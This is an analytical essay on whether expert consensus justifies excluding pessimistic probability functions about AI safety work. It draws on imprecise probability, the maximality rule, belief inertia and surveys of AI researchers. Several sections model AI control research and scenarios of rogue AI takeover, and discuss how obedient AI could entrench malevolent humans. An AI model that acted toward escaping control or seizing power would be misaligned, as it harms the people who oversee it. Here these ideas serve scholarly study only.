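# Expert agreement on AI safety work as a reason to exclude dissenting probability judgements

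## How a single probability function can block the case for AI safety work

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Many of its supporters argue that the future could hold an enormous number of lives and that AI may determine how that future goes, so even a small improvement in the odds of a good outcome would matter a great deal. This argument relies on probabilities that nobody can measure, and philosophers disagree about how a careful person should represent such uncertainty. On one well-developed view, the case for safety work fails if there is even one pessimistic way of assigning the probabilities that the person cannot rule out. A natural reply is that the people who know most about AI overwhelmingly favour safety work, so one may set the pessimistic assignment aside as unreasonable. Whether expert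 agreement can justify that step depends partly on decision theory and partly on who the experts are and how they came to agree.

### Sets of probability functions

The orthodox approach represents a person's uncertainty with a single probability function (also called a credence function), which assigns a precise degree of belief to every possibility. These probabilities give every act an expected value, which is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this approach, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected value.

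Critics find this much precision implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems right, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would be wrong. The alternative is to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, which philosophers call a credal set or a representor. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinion. The essay *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) describes a person who might put the probability that a pause in AI development lowers existential risk at anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, without favouring any number in between.

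The main reason for using a set of probability functions is that evidence can be too thin, or too conflicted, to support one number. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) considers charities that hand out anti-malarial bednets. Saving children's lives might raise the future population or lower it, and there are serious reasons on both sides. It is even harder to tell whether a larger population would be good. Mogensen argues that a single probability distribution over these questions would radically understate how uncertain anyone ought to be.

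With a set of probability functions, an act has many expected values, so "choose the act with the highest expected value" is no longer a usable rule. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several possible replacements. The most relevant here is maximality, under which one act is better than another only if it has higher expected value under every function in the credal set. Mogensen's definition adds that a person is indifferent between two acts if and only if their expected values are equal under every function. Otherwise, the person has no determinate preference.

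Suppose a safety project will either help, which is worth +100 compared with doing nothing, or backfire, which is worth −100. The credal set contains two probability functions, P and Q.

- Under P, the project helps with probability 0.60 and backfires with probability 0.40. Its expected value is 60 − 40 = +20.
- Under Q, the project helps with probability 0.45 and backfires with probability 0.55. Its expected value is 45 − 55 = −10.

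Inaction has value 0 under both P and Q. Neither the project nor inaction is better than the other, because the project does better than inaction under P and worse under Q. Adding ninety-eight more functions as favourable to the project as P would not change this, but removing Q would make the project strictly better. The size of the expected loss under Q makes no difference, so a value of −0.001 would block the preference for the project just as −10 would.

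Call any function like Q, under which safety work has lower expected value than inaction, a backfire-heavy function.

### Why incomparable differs from equally good

Someone who ranks neither option above the other need not think they are equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, distinguishes an indifferent person, who has concluded that the options are equally preferable, from an undecided person, who has reached no such conclusion.

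If two options are equally good, any small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Suppose the safety project also produces useful software, worth a guaranteed +1. In the example, the expected values rise from +20 and −10 to +21 and −9, but there is still no preference, so the project and inaction were not equally good. The side benefit would have to be worth more than 10 to make a difference. A supporter of safety work who faces a backfire-heavy function therefore cannot restore the case for it by pointing to a modest extra benefit.

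Maximality still permits both options as far as their expected consequences go. The person may have other reasons to choose one, such as a promise or a professional duty, but can no longer claim that safety work has the better consequences in expectation.

Other rules give different answers in the same example. Γ-maximin, which Troffaes covers, ranks acts by their lowest expected value in the set, so it favours inaction (0 against −10). Γ-maximax ranks them by their highest and favours the project. Averaging P and Q with equal weights gives +5, which also favours the project, but the weights need a justification. A person who adopted a set because no single function had enough support will usually find a single weighting no easier to defend.

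Mogensen takes maximality seriously because it has a person strictly prefer one act to another only when that act is better under every function the person regards as admissible. Any rival rule of the same general type will sometimes produce a strict preference when this condition is not met. Mogensen also admits that maximality has a drawback. With three or more options, it can permit an act that is not the best under any function in the set, because each alternative may do worse than that act under some function.

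### How safety work could make things worse

This matters only if a probability function that puts heavy weight on safety work backfiring is at least a candidate for membership in the set. That requires some account of how well-meant safety work could do harm, and several have been proposed.

The most familiar worry is that safety research speeds up AI capabilities. A technique that makes a system more dependable usually makes it more useful too, which attracts customers and investment, so more dangerous systems arrive sooner. Another worry is that a company with safeguards may treat the problem as solved and release a system it would otherwise have held back. Safety work can also displace better work, because someone drawn into a fashionable line of research might have reduced the risk more by doing something else.

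Safety work could also do harm by succeeding, though this possibility is less familiar. An AI system that reliably obeys people may obey people with bad aims. If safety work lowers the chance that AI systems seize power but raises the chance that a cruel or fanatical group of humans holds it permanently, it might do more harm than good. Safety work might also change how states building AI compete with each other, and in the worst case make a war with new weapons more likely.

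The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni points out that these accounts involve two kinds of ignorance. People may be wrong about whether a project steers the world away from the outcome it targets, and about how that outcome compares with whatever would replace it.

Almost any act could backfire, so showing that an act has negative expected value requires numbers, not just a story about how it might cause harm.

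### A worked case

In 2025 DiGiovanni modeled the value of AI control, a branch of safety research that tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have goals their developers did not intend. The model assumes that the long-run future will soon settle into one of four lasting conditions: a rogue AI's values prevail and spread through space, benevolent human values do, malevolent human values do, or something else happens. The last category is broad and includes catastrophes after which nobody from Earth settles space.

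Control work shifts probability between the four conditions, and the shifts must add up to zero. The net effect of the work compared with inaction is the sum of each shift multiplied by the value of its condition. The table below shows one of several pairs of cases that DiGiovanni works through. Its two functions differ only in the value they assign to a future under benevolent human values.

| Future | Change in probability | Value (first function) | Contribution | Value (second function) | Contribution |
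|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

Under both functions, control work cuts the chance of a rogue AI takeover by two percentage points, as its supporters want. With the other numbers held fixed, its net effect is positive only if the value of the benevolent human future exceeds 1.42.

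This can be treated as a difference in probabilities, even though what changes is a value, because "benevolent human values prevail" covers a huge range of possible futures. People might reflect for a long time and build something wonderful, or they might commit early to a narrow or mistaken idea of the good and never revise it. The figures 2.0 and 0.2 are averages over such futures, and two people who agree on the value of each detailed future will still reach different averages if they assign different probabilities to them.

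DiGiovanni presents the inputs as wild guesses within ranges, from 0 to 1 for the value of the rogue AI future and from 0.2 to 2 for the benevolent human one. The second function shows that a negative result is consistent with those ranges, but not that the ranges are reasonable. It sets the benevolent human future at 0.2, the very bottom of its range, and the rogue AI future at 0.7. Many people will immediately reject the idea that a future under benevolent humans is worth less than one under a rogue AI.

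Rejecting it does not solve the problem, because another of DiGiovanni's pairs does not depend on it. In that pair, the rogue AI future is worth 0, the benevolent human one 0.6, the malevolent human one −0.1 and the remaining possibilities 0.5. If control work lowers the chance of a rogue takeover by 0.005 and that of the remaining possibilities by 0.010, the net effect is +0.0005. If it accidentally raises the chance of a takeover by 0.005 and lowers that of the remaining possibilities by 0.020, the net effect is −0.0045. In both cases a future under benevolent humans is worth more than one under a rogue AI, but the work reduces the chance of a takeover only in the first.

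In another pair, the work lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.002 both times, and the values also stay fixed. The effect is +0.0010 when all of that probability goes to the benevolent human future, but −0.0003 when four-fifths of it goes to the "other" category, which has a value of −0.2 in this pair. So anyone who wants to exclude backfire-heavy functions from the credal set has to reject at least three kinds of pessimism: about how good a human future would be, about whether the work reduces the risk of a takeover, and about what happens instead if it does.

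### The claim that no reasonable set contains such a function

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill believe that pessimism about AI safety work can be too extreme to be reasonable. *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) defends their view that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. The argument requires the long-run benefits of something like AI safety work to exceed the best available short-run benefits. Their short-run benchmark is bednets, which save a life for roughly $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

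Greaves and MacAskill then construct a deliberately pessimistic case in which only 10¹⁴ people will ever live in the future, the risk of an AI catastrophe is just 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending removes just 0.001% of that risk. The spending would save 10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is well below the figure for bednets. They regard this combination of beliefs as unreasonable for someone with a single probability function. In section 7.4 they extend the claim to representors, which are sets of probability functions. They do not think any reasonable representor even contains a function under which work on AI risk saves so few lives, though they say this seems "less clear" than the claim about a single function. The wording discussed here is from the 2021 working paper, which later became the second chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's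 *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

In one respect, they claim more than a defender of safety work needs. A function under which $100 saves 0.001 lives still ranks safety work slightly above inaction. Excluding every function at or below that level would also exclude all those that give heavy weight to safety work backfiring.

But the gloomy case assumes only a small future, a small risk and a small reduction in that risk, with no harm. On DiGiovanni's functions, the stakes are large and the work does net harm in expectation. A person can find the first kind of pessimism absurd without having any view on the second. DiGiovanni makes roughly this point in complaining that Greaves and MacAskill understate how easily an intervention could backfire. They do touch on the possibility of harm elsewhere in the paper, where they call it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than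 counterproductivity". That seems right, but it does not settle whether the expected value is positive. A project with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing two units of harm is more likely to succeed than to backfire, yet its expected value is −0.2.

Greaves and MacAskill offer the exclusion as their own judgement ("we don't ourselves think") and do not appeal to what AI researchers or anyone else believes. They acknowledge that the issue is contentious when they discuss the version for a single probability function.

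### DiGiovanni's premises and the 2026 competition

DiGiovanni's numerical model belongs to a broader argument about unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some possible consequences at all, or conceiving of them only in coarse terms. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. That person would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have backed the violent spread of Christianity instead. Greaves and MacAskill believe ordinary expected value can handle this if one adds a catch-all category for everything one has not thought of. DiGiovanni believes it cannot, and argues from three premises. The normative premise is that preferring one act to another on impartial grounds requires an argument that it has higher expected value, in the sense that an idealised version of oneself could be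 expected to rank it higher. The conceptual premise is that if one's grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, there is no such argument in either direction, and the acts are incomparable. The empirical premise is that people's grasp of the total consequences of any act is that coarse. It follows that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other, including safety work. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of this argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report 76 entries. The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, and the critiques had not significantly changed their minds. This is limited evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and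 another, Mogensen, had defended maximality as a plausible rule years earlier.

The winning essays tried to avoid this problem. Elliott Thornley, who took first prize, started from a weakness that Mogensen had noted, that maximality can permit acts that are not best under any function. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture of the other available acts has higher expected value than such an act under every function in the set, so a person can rule the act out. This may remove many options, but it does not help when the only options are safety work and inaction and each is best under some function, as in the example with P and Q. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, also thought that being best under one function was very weak support for an act that might look terrible under another.

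*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026), which won a joint second prize, argues against maximality. Vinding asks why one function should outweigh an otherwise strong consensus among the rest. If the expected value of an act ranges from just below zero to 1,000,000, maximality yields no preference between the act and doing nothing. If trivial evidence then moves the bottom of the range to just above zero, the act becomes strictly better. Vinding would replace this jump with degrees of betterness. In one simple illustration, for ranges that straddle zero, the degree is the sum of the lowest and highest expected values divided by the difference between them. The result lies between −1 and 1. For P and Q it is 10/30, or about 0.33, which moderately favours the project.

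The objection has force, but the remedy does not reliably favour safety work. The same formula gives about −0.36, a lean towards inaction, when applied to the two results in the table above, +0.0058 and −0.0122. The answer depends on where the ends of the range lie, and Clifton's main worry was that these are hopelessly fuzzy in practice. Mogensen's reservation was that whether one act is at least as good as another looks like a yes-or-no question, and it is unclear what a graded answer would mean.

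The other joint second prize went to an essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, on basing decisions on the interests of the particular people for whom an act's effect is clear. By the judges' account, then, all three winners changed how a person should use the credal set without changing which probability functions it contains. Greaves and MacAskill instead keep the troublesome functions out of the set.

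### The consensus argument

Exclusion needs a better basis than the personal judgement of two philosophers, and expert opinion is an obvious place to look for one. The following argument reconstructs how someone could support the exclusion, though none of the works discussed above states it in this form.

1. People who are well informed about AI and its risks overwhelmingly favour safety work over inaction.
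2. A probability function that informed opinion overwhelmingly rejects is unreasonable.
3. Unreasonable functions do not belong in the credal set.
4. So the set contains no backfire-heavy functions, and by maximality safety work is better than inaction.

One attraction of the argument is that it leaves the rest of the framework unchanged. Someone who accepts it can keep using credal sets and maximality and still conclude that safety work is worth doing.

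The argument also has a gap. Someone can favour safety work without rejecting every probability function under which the work does worse than inaction. An AI researcher whose own best guess is P, with a 60% chance that the project helps, will favour the project. But the researcher may think that a colleague who holds Q, and puts the chance at 45%, is mistaken but sensible. Q is then still reasonable by the researcher's own standards, however many colleagues share the researcher's best guess. The argument therefore works only if informed people both favour safety work and regard the contrary opinion as unreasonable.

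Expert agreement would have to rule out every probability function under which safety work does not have a higher expected value than inaction. This includes functions under which the two are exactly equal, since maximality requires a strictly higher expected value under every function. If expert agreement justified excluding most of the functions that give heavy weight to backfire but left one, there would still be no preference for safety work.

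## What it takes to remove a probability function from the set

Anyone who wants to exclude backfire-heavy functions from the credal set needs some idea of which functions belong in it. Greaves and MacAskill appeal to what a reasonable set would contain but give no test of reasonableness. On 31 July 2026 Robert Jones asked DiGiovanni for one in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer thread for people entering the competition. Jones marked the question "posted for Claude" (Anthropic's AI model).

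### Three standards for membership

Jones proposed two standards for which functions belong in the set. Under non-exclusion, the set contains every function that is consistent with one's evidence and with sound principles of reasoning. Under positive support, it contains a function only if some consideration that one has actually thought of supports it, which Jones called the function's sponsor. DiGiovanni replied on 4 August that neither standard was quite right, and that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, including people who use a single probability function. DiGiovanni suggested setting credences roughly as those people do, but including all the candidates whenever choosing among them seems arbitrary.

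Jones tested the standards on a case from the philosopher James Joyce, which Mogensen also discusses. An urn holds coins with one black side and one grey side. For every coin that lands grey with chance x, there is another that lands grey with chance 1 − x. A coin drawn at random could have any chance of landing grey, yet Joyce thinks one's credence that it will land grey should be exactly 1/2, because the possibilities balance. Jones asked why, if balance keeps lopsided functions out of the set here, a person should admit lopsided functions about consequences that nobody has thought of. A person with a particular reason to expect those consequences to be bad would already have thought of that reason and could weigh it on its merits.

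DiGiovanni answered that a person can have general reasons to think the unknown consequences do not balance without being able to name any of them. Jones accepted this and asked whether such general reasons justify only a limited spread of functions. If so, strong enough evidence in favour of safety work, including expert opinion, could make its expected value positive under every function, but no amount of evidence could do this if the spread is unlimited.

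Expert opinion can exclude very little under non-exclusion. Nine in ten specialists may favour safety work, and the work may still do harm, so their opinion is consistent with a probability function that gives heavy weight to backfire. Only a principle of reasoning that requires people to defer to experts could rule that function out, and a supporter of safety work would have to show that the principle applies to these experts and this question.

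Under positive support, the experts would have to discredit the function's sponsors. The backfire stories in the previous section, such as safety research speeding up AI capabilities, are possible sponsors, and many come from people who work on AI safety. An expert can take such a story seriously and still favour safety work on balance. If an expert showed that one of these mechanisms does not operate, the function would lose that sponsor because of the demonstration, regardless of how many experts agreed with it.

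DiGiovanni's standard gives expert opinion a larger role, because learning what experts think can make a choice less arbitrary. Suppose a person sees no reason to favour either 0.2 or 0.9 as their credence that safety work is beneficial, and then learns that most people who have studied the question are near 0.8. The person now has a reason to move towards 0.8, but must also decide how far. If that choice is arbitrary too, the set has to include functions that result from moving a long way as well as from barely moving.

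People exclude probability functions in everyday life without a formal standard. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers whether a friend named Jakob, who loves spicy food, will have an extraordinarily hot curry for dinner. A credence of 0.001 is clearly too low and 0.9 too high, although nobody could say what the objective chance is. Greaves and MacAskill's judgement about AI may be of the same kind. However, Vallinder has evidence from eating that curry with Jakob a few times in the past year, whereas nobody has observed how a safety project affected the far future.

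### Excluding small benefits also excludes harm

Greaves and MacAskill's claim concerned functions under which work on AI risk saves very few lives. In an online discussion of their paper, one reader found it slightly extreme to exclude functions with negative expected value as well. Another suggested that credal sets should be convex, which links the two exclusions. A convex set contains every blend of any two of its members, such as 30% of one function and 70% of another.

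Blending two probability functions blends their expected values in the same proportions. Suppose a set contains a favourable function, under which $100 of safety work saves 0.05 lives, and a backfire-heavy one, under which it loses 0.01 lives. A blend with about 82% of the weight on the backfire-heavy function has an expected value of 0.001 lives saved per $100, and Greaves and MacAskill say no reasonable set contains a function with that value. If they are right, and the favourable function belongs in the set, the backfire-heavy one does not.

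This makes their claim stronger than it looks, but no more plausible. A person who finds both functions reasonable can reverse the argument and conclude that a reasonable set contains a function with a value of 0.001. Greaves and MacAskill therefore cannot exclude very small benefits while staying neutral on whether the work might do net harm.

They could avoid this by rejecting convexity, which is a controversial requirement. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) notes that some philosophers require it and others merely find it useful in some cases. But a set with a gap in the middle is hard to defend here, because it would mean that an optimist and a pessimist about safety work are both reasonable and anyone halfway between them is not.

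### Updating can help without excluding anything

The consensus argument is meant to remove backfire-heavy functions from the set on the grounds that they are unreasonable. A supporter of safety work might not need to remove them, because expert opinion is evidence, and evidence can change a function so that it is no longer backfire-heavy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the standard way to update a credal set as applying Bayes' rule separately to each function that gave the evidence a probability above zero. Functions that gave it a probability of zero drop out, because Bayes' rule is undefined for them. All the others stay in the set with revised probabilities, even if they gave the evidence a very low probability.

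Suppose that safety work either helps or backfires, with equally large gains and losses. It then has higher expected value than inaction under any probability function that gives it more than a 0.5 chance of helping. If the functions in the set put that chance anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, those that put it below 0.5 block the preference for safety work.

Now a group of experts endorses the work. The likelihood ratio of their testimony is the probability that they would endorse the work if it helps, divided by the probability that they would endorse it if it backfires. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. A credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, so a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the credence to exactly 0.5. Any ratio above 4 moves the lowest function, and therefore every other function, above the threshold. With a ratio of 5, the range of 0.2 to 0.9 becomes roughly 0.56 to 0.98. Safety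 work is now better than inaction under maximality, even though no function has been removed from the set.

If backfire is three times as bad as success is good, the threshold rises to 0.75, since a 75% chance of gaining 1 offsets a 25% chance of losing 3. A credence of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. These are 12 times the starting odds of 1 to 4, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 12.

The requirement grows quickly as the lowest function becomes more pessimistic.

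| Lowest credence that the work helps | Ratio must exceed, if gain and loss are equal | Ratio must exceed, if the loss is three times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 297 |

The ratios can be this high only if the experts are unlikely to endorse safety work that backfires. Suppose they would endorse safety work with probability 0.9 if it helps. Then the probability that they would endorse it if it backfires must be below 0.225 for the ratio to exceed 4, and below 0.075 for the ratio to exceed 12. If the lowest credence is 0.01, the experts would have to be less than 1% likely to endorse work that backfires, even when gain and loss are equal.

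Unlike the consensus argument, the evidential route lets a person regard pessimists as reasonable people who have not yet taken the experts' opinion into account. It also avoids the gap in the consensus argument, because it does not require the experts to think that dissenters are unreasonable.

### Functions can disagree about the experts

So far the example has used the same likelihood ratio for every probability function in the set. But a probability function also assigns probabilities to what experts will say, and people disagree about how well experts can judge the long-run effects of safety work. If the set represents all the reasonable opinions on whether the work helps, it should also represent the reasonable opinions on how strong a piece of evidence an expert's endorsement is.

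The table below gives three functions. Under the optimistic and persuadable ones, experts are five times as likely to endorse work that helps as work that backfires. Under the sceptical one, they are equally likely to endorse either.

| Function | Credence before | Probability of endorsement if the work helps | Probability of endorsement if it backfires | Overall probability of endorsement | Credence after endorsement |
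|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.828 | 0.98 |
| Persuadable | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.324 | 0.56 |
| Sceptical | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.20 |

The persuadable and sceptical functions start with the same credence, but the experts' endorsement changes only the persuadable function's credence. The sceptical function assigns the endorsement a likelihood ratio of 1, so its odds stay at 1 to 4 and inaction still has the higher expected value under it. That result blocks the preference for safety work, however many experts endorse the work.

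Someone can take the sceptical function seriously without being hostile to experts, for example because they think that people who choose a career in AI safety would endorse safety work whatever its effect on the far future. Updating on the endorsement cannot remove this function, because the function gave the endorsement a probability of 0.9. A supporter of safety work needs another reason to exclude it, and that reason has to concern the experts' reliability.

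### Belief inertia

The sceptical function is an example of a problem that philosophers call belief inertia. If a credal set is wide enough, evidence may never narrow it.

Vallinder uses a coin of unknown bias to explain the problem. A person who knows nothing about the coin starts with a set that includes every way of spreading probability over its possible biases. They then see 500 heads and 500 tails in 1,000 tosses, which looks like excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair. Most functions in the set move towards 0.5. But for any number between 0 and 1, the set contains a function that was lopsided enough at the start to give that number as the probability of heads even after 1,000 tosses, so the range of credences is as wide as before.

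Removing the most extreme functions does not help. Joyce mentions, but does not endorse, keeping only functions that start within a narrower range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and that treat every interval of biases as possible. Vallinder proves that for any sequence of tosses and any value in the starting range, some permitted function will have that value afterwards. The proof uses beta distributions, which behave as if the person had already seen some imaginary heads and tails. A function with 19,625 imaginary heads and 80,000 imaginary tails starts with a probability of heads of about 0.197, and 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses raise this only to 0.200.

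A limit on stubbornness solves the problem in this case. Peden and colleagues use a set whose most extreme members give heads a probability of 0.01 and 0.99, each with the weight of only 100 imaginary tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, these credences move to about 0.46 and 0.54. The corresponding fix for safety work would be to require every function in the set to treat expert endorsement as at least moderately informative. A minimum likelihood ratio of 5 would exclude the sceptical function and raise the lowest credence from 0.2 to 0.56. This minimum is hard to defend because it requires everyone to grant that these experts can tell good safety work from bad, whereas a limit on imaginary tosses restricts how strongly someone can hold an opinion about a coin before seeing it tossed.

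Vallinder argues against the view that a rational person's set must contain all and only the functions compatible with their evidence. This view resembles Jones's non-exclusion standard. Vallinder shows that, given further assumptions about how few things can rule a function out, the view leads to inertia almost everywhere. A person's credence in any claim would cover the whole range from 0 to 1 unless their evidence logically settled the claim. Vallinder takes this as a decisive reason to reject the view.

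A defender of safety work can use this result against someone who admits the sceptical function only because nothing strictly rules it out, since the same policy would stop that person from learning that a coin is roughly fair. In the handout *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, Bradley writes of sets that contain every possible function: "If you're accommodating inductive sceptics, you can't expect to learn!" Such sets even include functions on which seeing heads makes another head almost impossible. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets, so a person can use sets without accepting inertia.

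Joyce is willing to accept inertia for the coin, on the grounds that someone who knows nothing about its bias also does not know how tosses should change their opinion. Similar reasoning is a problem for defenders of safety work, because a person could be equally ignorant about the link between expert opinion and how the far future goes.

Vallinder also concludes that deferring to experts could almost never break the inertia for a strict evidentialist. If an expert reached a fairly precise opinion by going beyond the evidence, anyone who defers to that expert does so too. And a person who starts with credences from 0 to 1 in everything has the same range of credences about whether someone is an expert. This objection is much weaker against people who have already given up strict evidentialism, as Vallinder recommends, but they still have to establish that the person they defer to is an expert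 on the question.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out that inertia can also make a person's final beliefs depend on whether they became aware of new possibilities before or after they received the evidence, and finds this hard to accept. Two people could know the same backfire stories and survey results and still end up with different credal sets, because only one of them heard the stories before the results.

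### Rules that discard bad predictors

Some economists, statisticians and philosophers instead propose discarding functions that predicted the evidence badly. Cattaneo, in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, notes that ordinary updating loses information about which functions predicted an event better. If one function gave an event a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.001, both stay in the set on equal terms after the event happens.

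The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the most drastic alternative in 1993. Under their maximum likelihood rule, a person keeps only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, observes that a person might want to drop the very poor predictors but keep those that did almost as well as the best. Cheng's rule moves the whole set part of the way towards the best predictors, and how far depends on how willing the person is to discard functions.

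Others choose a number α between 0 and 1 as a cut-off and discard a function if it gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability that any function in the set gave it. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, apply a test of this kind to what they call theories, each of which combines an initial belief with an account of how the data arise. Their test can therefore discard one person's theory and keep another's when the two people agree about safety work but disagree about experts. They repeat the test on all the evidence so far each time new evidence arrives, so a discarded theory can return later. Seamus Bradley's *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* defends a small change to the update rule that restores learning, and Peden and colleagues examine Bradley's rule under the name Alpha Cut.

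When α is 0.5 and the experts endorse safety work, the cut-off is half the highest probability that any of the three functions in the table gave to that endorsement. The sceptical function gave the highest, 0.900, so the cut-off is 0.450. The optimistic function, at 0.828, stays in the set, while the persuadable function, at 0.324, is removed. The two remaining functions have credences of 0.98 and 0.20 that the work helps, so there is still no preference between safety work and inaction.

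No value of α removes the sceptical function, because the other functions are measured against it. All three functions survive if α is below 0.36. Only the sceptical one survives if α is above 0.92, or under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In either of those cases, the experts' endorsement of safety work would make inaction strictly better than safety work.

The outcome is different if the sceptical function has already been excluded on other grounds. The optimistic function is then the best predictor, and with α at 0.5 the persuadable function still falls below the cut-off. This matters when backfire is three times as bad as success is good, because ordinary updating raises the persuadable function only to 0.56, short of the 0.75 it needs, while discarding it leaves only the optimistic function, at 0.98. So a discarding rule can give supporters of the consensus argument the result they want,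 but only once the sceptical function has been excluded for some other reason.

Excluding the persuadable function is also odd. It combines pessimism about safety work with trust in experts, so it gave the experts' endorsement a low probability. Someone with these views has a good reason to change their mind after the endorsement, and they can use Bayes' rule to work out by how much. Excluding their view because the endorsement surprised them penalises them for trusting the experts.

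Discarding rules have problems with ordinary evidence too. Peden and colleagues set α at 0.75 and start with functions that give heads probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. After a single toss lands heads, the rule discards a function that gave heads a probability of 0.7. They also construct a case in which someone using the rule pays 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and another 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, and so is certain to lose 0.2. This happens because the person discards different functions when considering each bet. Bradley acknowledges that the rule satisfies only a weaker concept of coherence.

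The choice of α also needs a defence. In machine learning, *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) uses the same kind of cut-off to decide which models to keep, and gives an example in which α = 0.9 produces a set that leaves out the truth. A lower α gives a larger set, which is less likely to leave out the truth, but a single α is no easier to defend than a single weighting of the functions. Vallinder also objects to a simpler rule, which discards any function that gave the evidence a probability below some fixed threshold. The result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, and the rule can leave a person with no functions.

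### Whether a survey is the right kind of evidence

Discarding rules work well for a coin because its bias directly affects how often it lands heads, so a function that is wrong about the bias will eventually predict the tosses badly. The long-run value of safety work does not directly affect survey answers. It can influence them only if respondents have some ability to detect it, and under the sceptical function, they have no such ability.

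A survey could still count against the sceptical function. If the experts had opposed safety work, that function would have given their answer a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.676 for the persuadable function. With α at 0.5, both the sceptical and the optimistic functions would have been removed. But supporters of safety work appeal to a favourable survey, which is what the sceptic expected.

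Better evidence would show whether experts can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose that five of ten past safety projects helped and five did harm, and that experts endorsed all five good ones and rejected four of the five bad ones. If the endorsement probabilities in the table apply to each project separately, this record is about 900 times as probable under the persuadable function as under the sceptical one, so almost any cut-off would remove the sceptical function. Ordinary updating on the record would also increase trust in experts under any function that left open how reliable they are.

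Nobody could compile such a record for effects on the far future. The nearest substitute is a record of shorter-run judgements, such as whether a safety technique worked as its developers predicted. In the same question-and-answer thread, DiGiovanni doubts that good calibration on near-term questions carries over to the far future with enough precision to settle whether an act is good or bad. In line with this doubt, the sceptical function can assign experts high reliability on near-term results and none on long-run value. It then predicts a good near-term record just as well as the persuadable function does, so no rule that compares their predictions can remove it. Excluding it requires an argument that skill in judging near-term results carries over to the far future.

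## What surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders asked and found

The consensus argument starts from the factual premise that informed people overwhelmingly favour safety work over inaction. The longest-running evidence on AI researchers' views on safety comes from surveys that Katja Grace led at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) gives the fullest account, reporting the 2022 and 2023 surveys and comparing them with the 2016 survey.

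### The question about safety research

For each survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. One question was "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..." Respondents chose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much more".

The question came with a definition. Safety research meant any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not primarily at improving their capabilities. It left out whatever reduction in risk comes from making systems more capable. Respondents also saw four examples:

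- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, such as human extinction
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

In 2023, half the respondents saw a fifth example, finding and reducing bias in AI models. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

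| Answer | 2016 (167 people) | 2022 (263 people) | 2023 (1,329 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | 14 | 33 | 34 |
| More | 35 | 35 | 36 |
| About the same | 38 | 20 | 22 |
| Less | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Much less | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **More or much more** | **49** | **68** | **70** |

(AI Impacts' own page gives the 2022 total as 69%, probably because of rounding.)

Nearly all of the growth in support since 2016 is in the "much more" row. The share who wanted less safety research fell from 13% to 8%. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, a strong majority also favored giving safety research more priority.

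Journalists have sometimes overstated these figures. Writing in TIME about the 2023 survey, Pillay (2024) said that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but 30% of those who answered the question did not say it should be prioritized more.

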